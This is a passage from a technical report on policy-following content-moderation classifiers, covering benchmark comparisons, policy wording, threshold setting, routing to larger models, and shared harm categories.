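| Qwen3.5-35B with reasoning | 52.4 | 29.8 |
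| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never follows a change of policy. On half of the test, its accuracy was exactly 50% and its F1 was 65.9, close to what a model would get by blocking every image. A classifier can therefore score well on F1 by being strict, even if it can't tell which images the policy prohibits.

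PolicyShiftGuard leads partly because it was trained on pairs of policies that give opposite results for the same image, and the test measures the skill this training teaches. Half of the test cases also use the kinds of policy included in its training. On the other half, which uses 12 held-out policies, its accuracy fell from 86% to 70%. Gemini reached 78% on that half without any special training, and people reached 90%. PolicyShiftGuard's Policy Shift Score barely fell, from 73.8 to 70.4, so it still responded well to changes in policy. But a company with unfamiliar rules would also care about other errors, and Gemini made fewer of those on the held-out policies.

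### Does training on policies carry over to other policies?

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment on this question in *UNIGUARD*. They trained a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a single prompt, a long conversation or the log of an AI agent at work. They then trained another version with extra examples based on PolicyGuardBench, a dataset for judging whether an agent's actions broke a given policy.

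The extra training raised F1 on PolicyGuardBench's own test from 64.8 to 70.3. On DynaBench, which uses rules written by users, F1 rose only from 74.9 to 75.3. Scores on a third test, which covers the general safety of agents, also hardly changed. That test doesn't depend on a supplied policy, so there was less reason to expect a gain.

The model may have learned PolicyGuardBench's kind of policy rather than how to read policies in general. The two tests are also very different, and practice at judging an agent's actions might not help much with DynaBench rules such as "Never use emojis". The experiment involved only one very small model and one source of extra policies, so broader training might still carry over better.

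Two larger guard models show a similar pattern. PolicyGuard-4B, which specializes in policy violations by agents, scored 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench, while DynaGuard-4B scored 59.3. On DynaBench, DynaGuard led 75.5 to 72.0. Before training on any policies of this sort, Pham and colleagues' model scored within a point of DynaGuard on DynaBench, so a good score on that benchmark is weak evidence of unusual skill at reading policies.

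### Long policies with exceptions

The tests so far mostly change one rule and check one label. A real policy may have dozens of rules, some of which modify others. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such policies, using 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot on subjects including privacy, fraud, defamation and specialized advice. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model has to list exactly the rules the conversation breaks.

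The easiest policies have about 16 separate rules, which the model can check one by one. Some of these rules are distractors that concern the topic of the conversation but don't apply to anything in it. Policies at the next level add exceptions and conditions, which bring the total to about 29 rules. For example, a harm-reduction service might ban advice on taking recreational drugs, except for warnings about dangerous combinations, and require the chatbot to mention emergency services whenever it gives such a warning. The hardest policies average 33 rules and are policies of this kind rewritten in an invented vocabulary with its own concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about fraud or privacy.

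The table shows the percentage of the time that models listed exactly the right rules. "Whole policy" means the model received all the rules at once, and "rule by rule" means it judged each rule in a separate call.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Dependent rules | New frameworks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, rule by rule | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
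| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, rule by rule | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B, rule by rule | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

These scores understate accuracy on individual rules, because a mistake on one rule makes the whole answer wrong. If mistakes on different rules were independent, getting all 16 rules right 54% of the time would require about 96% accuracy on each rule, as would getting all 29 right 35% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop between these levels to the difficulty of exceptions and conditions, but for GPT-5.5 the longer list of rules could account for nearly all of it.

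gpt-oss-safeguard does worse by the same calculation. Its accuracy per rule would be about 94% with separate rules and 87% with dependent ones, so its error rate roughly doubles. Most of the loss disappears when the model judges one rule at a time, but in this part of the test Zhang and colleagues had already organized the relevant context for each rule. A company that split up its policy this way would have to work out for itself which exceptions affect which rules, and then pay for about 29 calls instead of one.

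With separate rules, models often reacted to a keyword without checking who said it or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. With dependent rules, they commonly applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't apply. A classifier that does this might label a request for a recreational dose as a question about dangerous combinations because it contains the word "antidepressant".

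More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most on the hardest policies. On a measure that allows a few wrong rules, high reasoning effort added 5.5 points for policies with dependent rules and 14.5 for those with new frameworks, but very little for those with separate rules.

Language models wrote all the conversations and policies in SafePyramid and chose the correct labels by majority vote. Experts reviewed random samples and agreed with over 90% of what they checked. If 1% of the labels were wrong, about 28% of the 33-rule answers would contain at least one error, so a perfect classifier would score only about 72% when it has to match the whole list. The benchmark dates from June 2026, so newer general-purpose models would probably do better.

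### Getting every policy right at once

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard uses a similarly strict measure. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted a message as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy. The table compares the results with F1 scores on two public test sets, all in percent.

| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
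|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The meaning of a 46.3% score depends on the number of policies, which OpenAI doesn't state. With five policies and independent mistakes, the model would need to be right about 86% of the time on each, because 0.86 to the fifth power is about 0.47. With two policies it would need 68%, and with ten it would need 93%. Mistakes probably aren't independent, since an ambiguous message is likely to cause mistakes under several policies. In that case, the accuracy on each policy would be lower than these figures.

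The comparison between models is more useful than the score. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scores 14 points higher than gpt-oss-120b, the general model OpenAI made it from, but it leads by less than 3 points on the public sets, which have one fixed label per message. A company that looked only at the public sets would see hardly any benefit from the extra training.

OpenAI presumably used its own policies for the internal test, and it scored the answers against its own labels. The models might score lower on another company's policies, particularly if those contain kinds of rules that OpenAI doesn't use. The 20-billion-parameter version scored only 2.7 points lower than the larger one, so a company with limited hardware would lose little on this measure by using it.

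### What CoPE's makers found

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on messages and policies that they had kept out of its training. The table gives F1 scores in percent, with gaps where a subject was outside a fixed classifier's taxonomy. The researchers left out those scores because they had found that the classifiers did too badly on such subjects for a fair comparison.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
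|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech (public Ethos set) | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | – | 52 |

CoPE beats Llama Guard 3 by 17 points on its own team's hate speech test, but by only one point on the public Ethos set. The team's test includes policies that depart from the usual definition of hate speech, so a fixed classifier should do worse there. It also uses policies written in the same format as CoPE's training policies, which gives CoPE an advantage that has little to do with reading unfamiliar text. These scores don't show how much each factor contributes.

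Harassment is CoPE's weakest subject. GPT-4o did far worse on it, catching only 17% of violations, although everything it flagged was a violation. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the data was inconsistent or the subject is harder. In May 2026, Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, tested 16 models on new policies, and none scored above 75% on harassment, which makes it less likely that the problem lies in CoPE's training alone. Zentropi's newer model, CoPE-B-A4B, scored 72%.

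That comparison also covers drugs. Claude Opus 4.6 led with an F1 of 87%, ahead of CoPE-B-A4B at 76%, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard at 75% and Llama Guard 4 at 55%. The policy allowed about a third of the messages that CoPE-B-A4B flagged, which would be a serious problem for the harm-reduction service. But the test was probably very small, because every model's recall on drugs matches a whole number of examples out of 30, which suggests that only about 30 messages broke a policy. Catching or missing one more message would change a model's recall by about 3 points, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

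### Zentropi's steerability scores

Zentropi describes steerability as the ability to follow different policies on the same content instead of applying a fixed taxonomy. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) gives steerability scores for six models but no formula for calculating them, so a score of 0.766 doesn't necessarily mean that a model follows 77% of policy changes.

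| Model | Steerability score |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.622 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.045 |

Zentropi made both the test and CoPE-B-S1, and it published the scores while promoting the model. But it ranked a competitor's model first, and it claims only that CoPE-B-S1 is the most steerable model of its size. CoPE-B-S1 leads gpt-oss-120b, a general model with no special training on moderation policies, by 0.042. Without the number of test items, it is hard to tell whether that difference is meaningful. The table also omits gpt-oss-safeguard, which would have been a more natural comparison.

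Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b both had an average F1 of 75% in Zentropi's earlier comparison, in May, but their steerability scores are 0.516 and 0.724 respectively. Claude was even the best of the 16 models on drugs. If both tests are sound, a model can apply most policies well and still often fail to change its label when a policy takes an unusual position. In the May comparison, Claude caught 95% of violations on average, but only 65% of its flags were correct, which would fit a model that tends to block sensitive content even when the policy allows it.

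### Comparing results across the tests

Two of these tests, run by unconnected teams, rank the same families of model in the same order, even though one uses images and the other appears to use text. In both, GPT-5.4 is ahead of the Claude model and Llama Guard 4 is close to zero. This makes Zentropi's ranking more believable, at least for large differences. It also fits the Goldman Sachs case and the failed attempts to adapt Llama Guard by rewriting its prompt. Giving Llama Guard 4 a new policy is unlikely to be enough for a company whose policy differs from Meta's in the details.

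The evidence on specialized policy-conditioned classifiers is less settled. CoPE and PolicyShiftGuard were both trained on policies that give opposite labels to the same content, and both did well, but in tests run by their makers. DynaGuard did poorly in tests run by two outside teams. It is plausible that training on contradictory policies works and other training doesn't, but to confirm it, an outside team would have to run CoPE and DynaGuard on the same flip test, and these studies don't include that comparison.

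Reasoning made models more likely to follow a policy change in both the deletion test and PolicyShiftBench, and in SafePyramid it mattered most when the rules were complicated. But in Zentropi's May comparison, gpt-oss-20b had the same average F1 with low reasoning as with its default setting. Policy length also matters. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard can usually apply one clear rule, so it would be a reasonable candidate for the harm-reduction service if the service needs a single exception for dangerous combinations. The same exception is much riskier in a policy with 30 rules, several of which modify each other. SafePyramid is the best evidence for this. Its policies are artificial, but its result for dependent rules is so low that mislabeled examples are unlikely to explain it.

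None of these tests had two companies label the same real messages under their own policies. Such a test would show how often the policies disagree, and whether a classifier follows each company's policy when they do. In a flip test, the tester invents the policies and so controls how often they disagree. A classifier with a flip score of 50% might therefore make very few mistakes for one company and hundreds a day for another.

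## Writing the policy, choosing a model and setting the threshold

The number of mistakes a borrowed classifier makes depends partly on how clearly the adopter writes its rules, which model it picks, and the score at which it acts. It makes sense to settle these in that order, because nobody can measure a model's accuracy on a policy that two employees read differently, and a threshold tuned for one model won't suit another.

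### Making the policy decidable

A rule is decidable if people who apply it separately to the same messages assign the same labels. Chakrabarti and colleagues gave every CoPE policy the same layout, which an adopter can copy. Each policy defines the subject, lists violations and exceptions, and gives some borderline examples.

Suppose the harm-reduction service starts with a vague rule: "Don't allow inappropriate discussion of recreational drugs." A more precise version might be:

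> A message breaks this rule if it offers to buy, sell or make a recreational drug, or asks for help doing so. Questions about a drug's effects, dangers, combinations or doses don't break it, even if the user plans to take the drug. For example, "Where can I buy more of this drug?" breaks the rule, but "Where can I get my pills tested?" doesn't.

A stranger could apply the second version without knowing anything about the service's mission.

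Vague wording is hard for its own author to spot. The CoPE team looked for it with a method called binocular labeling, which compares the labels that two wordings of one policy produce:

1. Write the policy, then have a language model reword it as thoroughly as possible without changing the meaning. Fix any odd phrasing by hand.
2. Have an AI labeler go through the same messages under each version.
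3. Set aside the messages that got the same label twice, and read only the mismatches.
4. For each mismatch, decide which label follows from the text, and find the word or missing definition that caused the disagreement.
5. Revise the original, reword it again, and repeat until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

F1 here treats one version's labels as the answer key for the other's. If the original flags 100 of 1,000 messages, the rewording flags 110, and 95 messages appear in both groups, F1 is 2 × 95 / (100 + 110), or 0.905. That is just high enough to stop. Somebody has to read only the 20 messages on which the two versions disagree, instead of all 1,000.

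The results below are invented. A 1 means the labeler decided that the message breaks the rule.

| Message | Vague rule | Vague rule, reworded | Precise rule | Precise rule, reworded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Is this drug dangerous with my antidepressant?" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Where can I get my pills tested?" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "How much of this drug could I take?" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Where can I buy more of this drug?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

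Under the vague rule, the first two messages change label with the wording, so the team would read them and notice that "inappropriate" has no definition. Both vague wordings flag the question about how much to take, so nobody reviews it, although the service wants to allow it. Binocular labeling only finds wording that models interpret inconsistently, so an adopter should also read a random sample of the messages whose labels match, to find wording that models consistently misinterpret. It's also worth having two colleagues label a hundred messages without conferring, because people may disagree even when two machine runs agree.

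Some rules will never meet the 0.9 requirement. Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that very subjective categories may not reach it, but suggest that the requirement is still useful because it forces a company to spell out its criteria. Spelling out the criteria helps with a word like "inappropriate", but not with OpenAI's rule on mass campaign messages, where the answer depends on how the customer will distribute the text. A company with a rule like that has to give the classifier the missing information, such as the number of recipients, or leave the decision to people.

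A smaller first step is to test one rule on several models with a few examples. ROOST's *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026) announced a one-hour workshop in which participants would bring one topic's rules and three to five examples, run them through several open models, and study the disagreements. If every model misinterprets the same sentence in the rules, its wording is probably the problem.

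### How much the wording matters

Even a decidable policy can produce different labels when only its presentation changes. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Policy-as-Prompt* with 2,115 playlist requests that people had typed into a music platform. They gave GPT-4o-mini a moderation policy in its original wording and in five variations with nearly the same meaning. The model was most accurate with the version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with the wordiest version. Switching from plain text to a data format such as JSON also changed its accuracy.

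Two of the variations, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but some requests were labeled differently under each. Each variation gave the wrong label for about 21% of requests, so the labels could have differed on as many as 42%, though the real figure was probably much lower. A company that looked only at accuracy would consider such an edit harmless, even though some requests that used to work for its users would stop working.

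The wordy version of the policy did poorly, but it added words without adding content, so its result isn't a reason to cut exceptions or examples. When Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to the policy in stages, average accuracy rose, although some categories gained more than others.

GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, and newer ones may be less sensitive. But DynaGuard also lost accuracy when researchers only reordered its rules. A cautious operator would rerun its test messages after every edit, even a corrected typo. Palla and colleagues also recommend a "prompt genealogy", a record of each change to the text and the reason for it. Without one, a company that notices a jump in blocked messages in March may be unable to trace it to a minor policy edit in February.

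### Letting software rewrite the policy

If small changes in wording affect accuracy, a computer can search for the wording that works best. Zentropi's *Optimizing our Policy Optimizers* (2026) describes three tools. The first writes many revisions of a policy, tests each with CoPE against the customer's labeled messages, and keeps those that improve accuracy. The second treats the policy as correct and proposes changes to labels that don't fit it. The third alternates between the first two until neither produces further gains.

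Zentropi's reason for changing the labels is valid but incomplete. Editing the policy can make earlier labels out of date, and people who label under time pressure make mistakes.

On Zentropi's own collection of mature policies, rewriting the policy alone raised F1 by 8.4% on average, and alternating raised it by 11.2%. Zentropi scored the second figure against labels that the tool had corrected, so some of the gain may come from moving the labels closer to the model's answers. The first figure could also be too high, because a search that tries many wordings on the same messages will find some that fit those messages by luck. A customer should therefore check the winning version on messages that the tool hasn't used.

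The greater risk is that the rule stops matching what the people who wrote it meant. Suppose the harm-reduction service's first draft allows questions about "dangers", and its staff have labeled "How much of this drug could I take?" as acceptable. The tool treats doses as outside "dangers" and changes that label to a violation. In the next round, it adds a clause against dose questions because the clause fits the changed labels. F1 rises, but the service now blocks a question it exists to answer, without anyone there having decided to block it.

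A company can check whether its policy has drifted by keeping a few hundred labels that the policy's owners have settled and that the tool can't see or change. If agreement with those labels falls while the reported F1 rises, the policy has drifted. Someone should also approve every edit that changes what the rule allows.

Palla and colleagues worry about a slower drift, in which policy writers come to prefer rules that models can process easily over rules that suit their community. They compare this to the broadcasting code of the 1950s and 1960s, which made American local television stations more alike. They offer no measurements to support this prediction, but an optimizer that keeps whichever wording scores highest applies the same pressure, and much faster than a committee would.

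### Choosing a model by four questions

In October 2026 ROOST, a nonprofit that maintains open-source safety tools, and the moderation company Musubi published the guide *Choosing and Routing Open Safety Models*. In their introduction to it, Ponak and colleagues list four questions for a company choosing a model: how accurate it is on the company's policy, what it costs at the company's scale, how fast it is, and how easily the company can steer it as the policy changes. Musubi makes one of the candidates, PolicyLM, but the questions don't obviously favor it.

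The questions don't need equal weight. Artificial Analysis treats speed and cost mainly as ways to choose between models that are already accurate enough, unless a firm limit rules a model out. Checking the firm limits first is therefore efficient. A live game, for example, can't hold every chat message for several seconds. The harm-reduction service may not want to send people's questions about illegal drugs to an outside company, in which case it needs an open-weight model it can run itself.

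The next criterion is accuracy on the company's own labeled messages. Ponak and colleagues recall the profanity filter that kept residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, from signing up for AOL in 1996 because the town's name contains a four-letter profanity. A test on messages from elsewhere would not have revealed this error. The test set also has to be large enough to separate the candidates. If it contains 100 violations, a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so a model that catches 88 and one that catches 91 are practically tied.

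A flip test then shows how well each remaining model would handle the next policy change. This matters most for a new company, whose rules may change every week.

Price is a poor guide to quality. On Zentropi's list of hosted prices from November 2026, a million tokens cost 1 cent with its own CoPE-B-S1, 3 cents with gpt-oss-120b, 18 cents with Llama Guard 4, $2.50 with GPT-5.4 and $5 with Claude Opus 4.6. Llama Guard 4 cost 18 times as much as CoPE-B-S1 and had by far the lowest steerability score of the six models listed. An adopter can also use different models for different rules. In *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Ponak mentions a guard model built only for suicide prevention. The children's game could run it alongside a general one.

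### When a dedicated classifier is better

A company with enough labels may not need a model that reads its policy. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the technical report that also contains the all-policies test, OpenAI suggests training a dedicated classifier for "more complex risks", since one trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's launch announcement, which recommended gpt-oss-safeguard for highly nuanced subjects that small classifiers handle badly. The two recommendations can both hold if the right choice depends on the number of labels. A small classifier with few examples won't learn a subtle boundary, so a model that can read and reason has the advantage. With 50,000 good examples, the small classifier's training data already covers most of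 the awkward cases.

*Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by Airbnb engineers Gibson and Elmalaha, gives a detailed comparison on a real company policy, Airbnb's rules on transparent pricing and payment. The classifier that checks content against these rules runs thousands of times a minute and has to answer within 200 milliseconds. It must rarely be wrong when it flags something, because a false alarm stops a legitimate listing or message from appearing.

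They started from a small Google model with about 2 billion effective parameters. With only a prompt of about 400 words, its F1 was 0.563 on 10,000 test examples. Training it on hundreds of thousands of Airbnb's own examples raised its F1 to 0.902, with a median delay of 35 milliseconds. With the same prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, which gives an F1 of about 0.88, and it took around 900 milliseconds.

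The trained classifier's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol was therefore small, and it mostly disappeared when the engineers gave every model a 2,700-word prompt with worked examples and common false alarms. That prompt added one to three points for the large commercial models. It helped the fast models only modestly, and they remained well behind the trained classifier. On this task, a dedicated classifier was mainly useful because it could match a large model's accuracy within a tight deadline.

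At thousands of requests a minute, the large commercial models also cost about a hundred times as much as the single rented graphics card that ran the trained classifier. The long prompt raised their cost by another 20% to 40%. It quadrupled the cost of the decision model Jev, because Jev's provider gave no discount for processing the same text again.

Airbnb built the winning classifier, and the scoring slightly favored it. For models that return a score, the engineers reported the F1 at the best threshold on the test data, but they had to judge most of the commercial models on their verdicts alone. With 10,000 examples, this probably made little difference.

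Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a large model with a good prompt for tasks with little traffic or rules that change weekly. In their test, renting a graphics card broke even somewhere between 15 and 30 requests a minute, before counting the work of labeling and training. A harm-reduction service that receives 2,000 messages a day averages fewer than two a minute, so it wouldn't save money by renting a card, although it might rent one for privacy. A children's game with a million messages a day averages almost 700 a minute, well above that range.

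### Setting the threshold on local traffic

A classifier with a recall of 90% that wrongly flags 2% of allowed messages sounds good enough for most purposes. Whether it is depends on prevalence. In general:

precision = recall × prevalence / [recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies this to 100,000 messages.

| Prevalence | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
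|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

Many public test sets are close to the first row, with about as many violations as allowed messages. A real service may be closer to the last row, where 22 of every 23 flags are mistakes. To get back to 70% precision at a prevalence of 0.1% without losing recall, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about 0.04% of allowed messages, down from 2%.

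What a score means also depends on how common violations are. A score is calibrated if it matches the real frequency of violations, so that 80% of messages scoring 0.8 are violations. Zentropi points out that no calibration can be universal, because every platform has a different mix of content. For example, a score of 0.8 might be calibrated on a test set where half the messages are violations. If only 5% of messages on another service are violations, and the messages are otherwise similar, only about 17% of those scoring 0.8 will be violations. A default threshold copied from the maker's documentation may therefore have a very different effect on the adopter's service.

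Once the scores are calibrated on local messages, the company can choose a threshold by comparing the harm of a missed violation with that of a false alarm. If a missed violation is k times as bad, the company should flag any message whose probability of being a violation is above 1 / (1 + k). The children's game might decide that missing a child in trouble is 19 times as bad as interrupting a harmless chat, which puts the threshold at 5%. The harm-reduction service might consider a blocked safety question four times as bad as a missed violation, so k is 1/4 and the threshold is 80%. These ratios are guesses, but writing them down lets people challenge them. A company can also set a low threshold for sending a message to a reviewer and a much higher one for blocking it.

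All of this requires a classifier that returns a score. Gibson and Elmalaha note that most of the commercial models they tested return only a verdict, which fixes the balance between false positives and false negatives. GPT-6.1 Sol favored recall when Airbnb needed precision, and the only way to change that was to rewrite the prompt.

Calibration requires labeled local messages, but a simple random sample is inefficient when violations are rare. If 0.1% of messages are violations, 1,000 random messages will contain about one. It is better to sort messages into bands by score, label a sample from each band, taking more from the high-scoring bands, and then weight each band's results by its share of the traffic.

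Precision is fairly easy to estimate this way, but recall isn't. Suppose a reviewer reads 500 messages that the classifier let through and finds no violations. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3 divided by the sample size, or 0.6%. In 100,000 messages, there could still be about 600 missed violations, while a service with a prevalence of 0.1% would have only 100 violations in total. Small companies should be suspicious of any precise claim about their own recall. They can learn more from the same effort by reading messages just below the threshold, where most misses are likely to be, and by testing whether the system catches invented violations.

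Before a new threshold takes effect, the company can apply it to last month's messages and see what it would have blocked. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash tests its moderation workflows on past data in this way.

### Sending hard cases to larger models and to people

Pereira's talk also covers how DoorDash stopped running an expensive language model on everything. Fast internal models now handle the obvious cases, and a language model scores only the ones that need more judgment. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind this kind of system in *SafeRoute*. A small guard model handles most messages reliably, and only a small fraction need the larger one.

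The two main ways to decide which messages go to the large model are a cascade and a router. In a cascade, the small model checks every message and passes on those it classifies with low confidence. A router assigns each message to one of the models before either runs. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, a simple router beat the best cascade on four of five datasets, apparently because a cascade runs the small model even on messages that the large one handles. This extra step matters less if the small model is hundreds of times cheaper to run, as some safety classifiers are.

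Suppose the children's game handles a million messages a day, of which 0.1% break a rule. Each check uses 2,000 tokens, most of them policy text. The small model is CoPE-B-S1 and the large one is GPT-5.4. Their prices come from Zentropi's list and exclude the cost of any text the models generate. A reviewer earns $30 an hour and reads one message a minute, so each review costs 50 cents. The error rates are assumptions.

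With the small model alone, set to catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of allowed messages, reviewers would have to read 20,880 messages a day. In the cascade, the operator lowers the small model's threshold so that it catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 4% of allowed messages. The operator then sends all 40,910 flagged messages to the large model, which keeps 95% of the violations and clears 95% of the false alarms.

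| Arrangement | Models | Messages for reviewers | Reviewers | Total per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small model, then people | $20 | 20,880 | $10,440 | $10,460 |
| Small model, large model, then people | $225 | 2,900 | $1,450 | $1,675 |

Both arrangements catch about 90% of violations. The cascade raises the precision of what reviewers see from 4% to 31% and costs about a sixth as much. Running GPT-5.4 on every message would cost $5,000 a day, not counting human review.

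The large model probably won't clear 95% of the false alarms, because messages that a small model misclassifies tend to be hard for a large one too. If it cleared only 70%, reviewers would have about 12,900 messages to read and the total cost would be around $6,670. That is still less than the cost without the large model, since nearly all of the money pays for reviewers' time.

The large model doesn't check messages that the small one lets through, so the first threshold should allow more false alarms, and reviewers should regularly read a random sample of unflagged messages. Messages on some subjects should skip scoring. The game might send any mention of self-harm straight to a person, because even a good large model adds another chance of missing it.

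Human review is also slow. The game can hold a message until a reviewer reads it, but someone who has already taken two drugs can't wait that long. The harm-reduction service needs a reply it can send immediately, with the warning signs and the emergency number, while a person reviews the rest.

The reviewers' decisions also serve as labels. At 2,900 decisions a day, the company would have over 20,000 labels within a week, enough to consider training a dedicated classifier. It would first have to add ordinary messages from the random samples, because reviewers mostly see cases that two models flagged as suspicious.

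### Signs that a transferred classifier is failing

The easiest sign to monitor is the share of messages flagged under each rule. If that share doubles in a week when neither the policy nor the product has changed, the users or their slang may have changed, or the vendor may have updated the model without much notice. A growing share of messages sent to the large model is a similar warning, and it also increases the bill.

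Reviewers' decisions are more informative. If they overturn 20% of the flags under most rules but 80% under the drug rule, the classifier is probably still applying another company's drug rule. Chakrabarti and colleagues want future versions of CoPE to learn from reviewers' corrections and from appeals. But users rarely appeal when a harmful message gets through, so learning from appeals alone would make the classifier steadily more permissive.

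A wrong label could come from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both, and Palla and colleagues warn that these causes are hard to separate. A company can start by giving the same policy and message to a second model. If both models make the same mistake, the wording is the first thing to check. If only the first does, its training is the more likely cause. It helps to change only one thing at a time, because a company that updates the model and the policy on the same day can't tell which caused the new errors.

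A classifier can also treat one subject differently from others for reasons that aren't in the policy. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, compared 496 pairs of requests that were alike except that one in each pair concerned China. On a 100-point scale, Perplexity's decision model rated the China-related requests 16 points more deserving of restriction, and Cloudflare's rated them 15.8 points more. Both are built on Alibaba's Qwen models. One of OpenAI's decision models showed almost no difference. Leybovich's company sells a fix, so it gains from finding a large problem, but anyone can repeat the method. The harm-reduction service could test the same question about ten drugs, or in English and Spanish, and look for differences in score that its policy doesn't explain.

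Users who get blocked often rephrase and try again. If the classifier blocks a question about taking a drug with an antidepressant, then allows the same question a minute later with the drug's name misspelled, at least one of those decisions is wrong. The operator can search its logs for such pairs and add them to the test set.

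## Choosing what to standardize: categories, rules, interfaces or tests

Every company that adopts a guard model must match its rules to the developer's categories, connect the software and build a test set. Companies could avoid some of this work by agreeing on harm categories, the rules themselves, the format of requests and answers, or tests. These options carry different risks because a common rule would replace part of each company's policy, while a common format would leave it unchanged.

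### Common categories

In 2024, the AI safety working group of MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, published a proof-of-concept list of 13 hazards, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, hate, privacy and specialized advice. Meta based the categories of its later Llama Guard models on this list. MLCommons used a version with 12 hazards for its AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024.

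In the Llama Guard 3 model card hosted by Microsoft, Meta says it used the list because guard models built on different policies are hard to compare, and because it hoped other companies would adopt common standards too.

Meta then used the MLCommons categories to compare three models on English responses. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.939, Llama Guard 2 0.877, and GPT-4 0.805. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15% of acceptable responses, compared with 4% for Llama Guard 3. But the test set was Meta's own, so the correct labels presumably followed Meta's reading of the categories, which Llama Guard 3 had learned from labeled examples. GPT-4 had only the written definitions, so some of its false alarms may be cases where it drew the line in a different but reasonable place. A fair comparison therefore requires companies to agree on the labels as well as the categories.

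Companies often mean different things by the same category name. Llama Guard 3's category for sexual content covers any response that contains erotica. Artificial Analysis's policy for gpt-oss-safeguard banned sexual content only if it involved minors or was non-consensual or exploitative, and it listed a request for a "steamy romance scene" between consenting adults as safe. If two companies with these rules each reported that 1% of their traffic broke their rule on sexual content, they would be counting quite different material.

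Specialized advice has a similar problem. Llama Guard 3 treats any specialized medical advice in a response as a violation, while Anthropic allows some if a qualified person reviews it first. A classifier that receives only the response can't detect whether that review took place. MLCommons partly accounted for this in AILuminate by separating out sexual content and specialized advice as contextual hazards, which are harmful in some settings and acceptable in others.

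A common list of categories can still help as an index. The harm-reduction service could file its drug rule under non-violent crimes, where Meta puts drug offenses, and keep its own wording. Anyone comparing two policies would then know which rules to read side by side. Test data would also be easier to find. Mo and colleagues had to relabel nine safety datasets before they could combine them, and a shared list might have saved them some of that work. A company can add the categories it needs, as Meta did with a 14th for abuse of tools that run code.

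However, a classifier may not be able to enforce every category on the list. Meta warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date factual knowledge, and it recommends more complex systems for products where those hazards matter a lot.

### Common rules where the law leaves little choice

Some rules hardly differ between companies. Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries, so a company has little reason to define it differently. A common rule should work for CSAM if it works for any category.

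Companies already share judgments about individual images through hash matching, which OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends to developers. Software turns each upload into a fingerprint and compares it with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. It can find a match even if someone has resized or compressed the file. Organizations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK supply the lists of fingerprints. A company that uses such a list accepts another organization's decision about every image on it. This is closer to sharing labels than to sharing a classifier, and it works because the decision about an image rarely depends on which website it appears on.

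Hash matching can't find a new image, and generative AI has made new images easier to produce. Finding them takes a classifier, and Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports fewer than five commercial ones. It is illegal to possess the material needed to train one, so an ordinary company has to use another company's classifier instead of collecting its own examples, having its staff label them and training a classifier on its own rules, as Roblox did for chat.

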